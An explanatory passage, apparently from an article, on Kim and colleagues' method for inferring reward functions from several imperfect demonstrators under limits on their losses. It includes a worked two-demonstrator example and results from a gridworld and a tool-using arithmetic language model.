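| Demonstrator | Maximum average loss | Possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.70 units | −1.85 to 1.12 |
| Patient | 0.15 units | −0.17 to 1.50 |
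| Both together | | −0.17 to 1.12 |

Each demonstrator rules out some values that the other allows. The learner can't yet be sure that A is better, but it has ruled out a large advantage for B. Huber contamination also produces a range of values, but by limiting the share of bad records. A limit on harm better fits a bias that affects every choice and usually does little harm.

The limits must be neither too strict nor too loose. If the engineer allowed the impatient demonstrator to lose only 0.3 units, A's advantage could be at most 0.48, and the learner would reject the true value. Very generous limits would keep the true value but rule out few others. Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the right set of reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and the limits are close to their actual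 losses.

In one test, Kim and colleagues simulated demonstrators in a grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. The error was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, but for a maximum-entropy learner it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

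They also trained a language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. On average, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version. Across the five demonstrators, most examples of each tool were wrong, so a method that rewards common behaviour tends to reward the mistakes.

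These demonstrators made up for each other's ignorance, but people who all had the same bias would not correct one another. If every demonstrator were equally impatient, adding more of them would leave the range for A's advantage at −1.85 to 1.12.

A program may also need a single reward function to act on. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline, such as random choice. With both demonstrators in the example, this rule gives an advantage of 1.12 for A, close to the true value of 1. With only the impatient one, who chooses A less than half the time, it gives −1.85. The range included the right answer, but the rule relies on the demonstrator doing better than chance.
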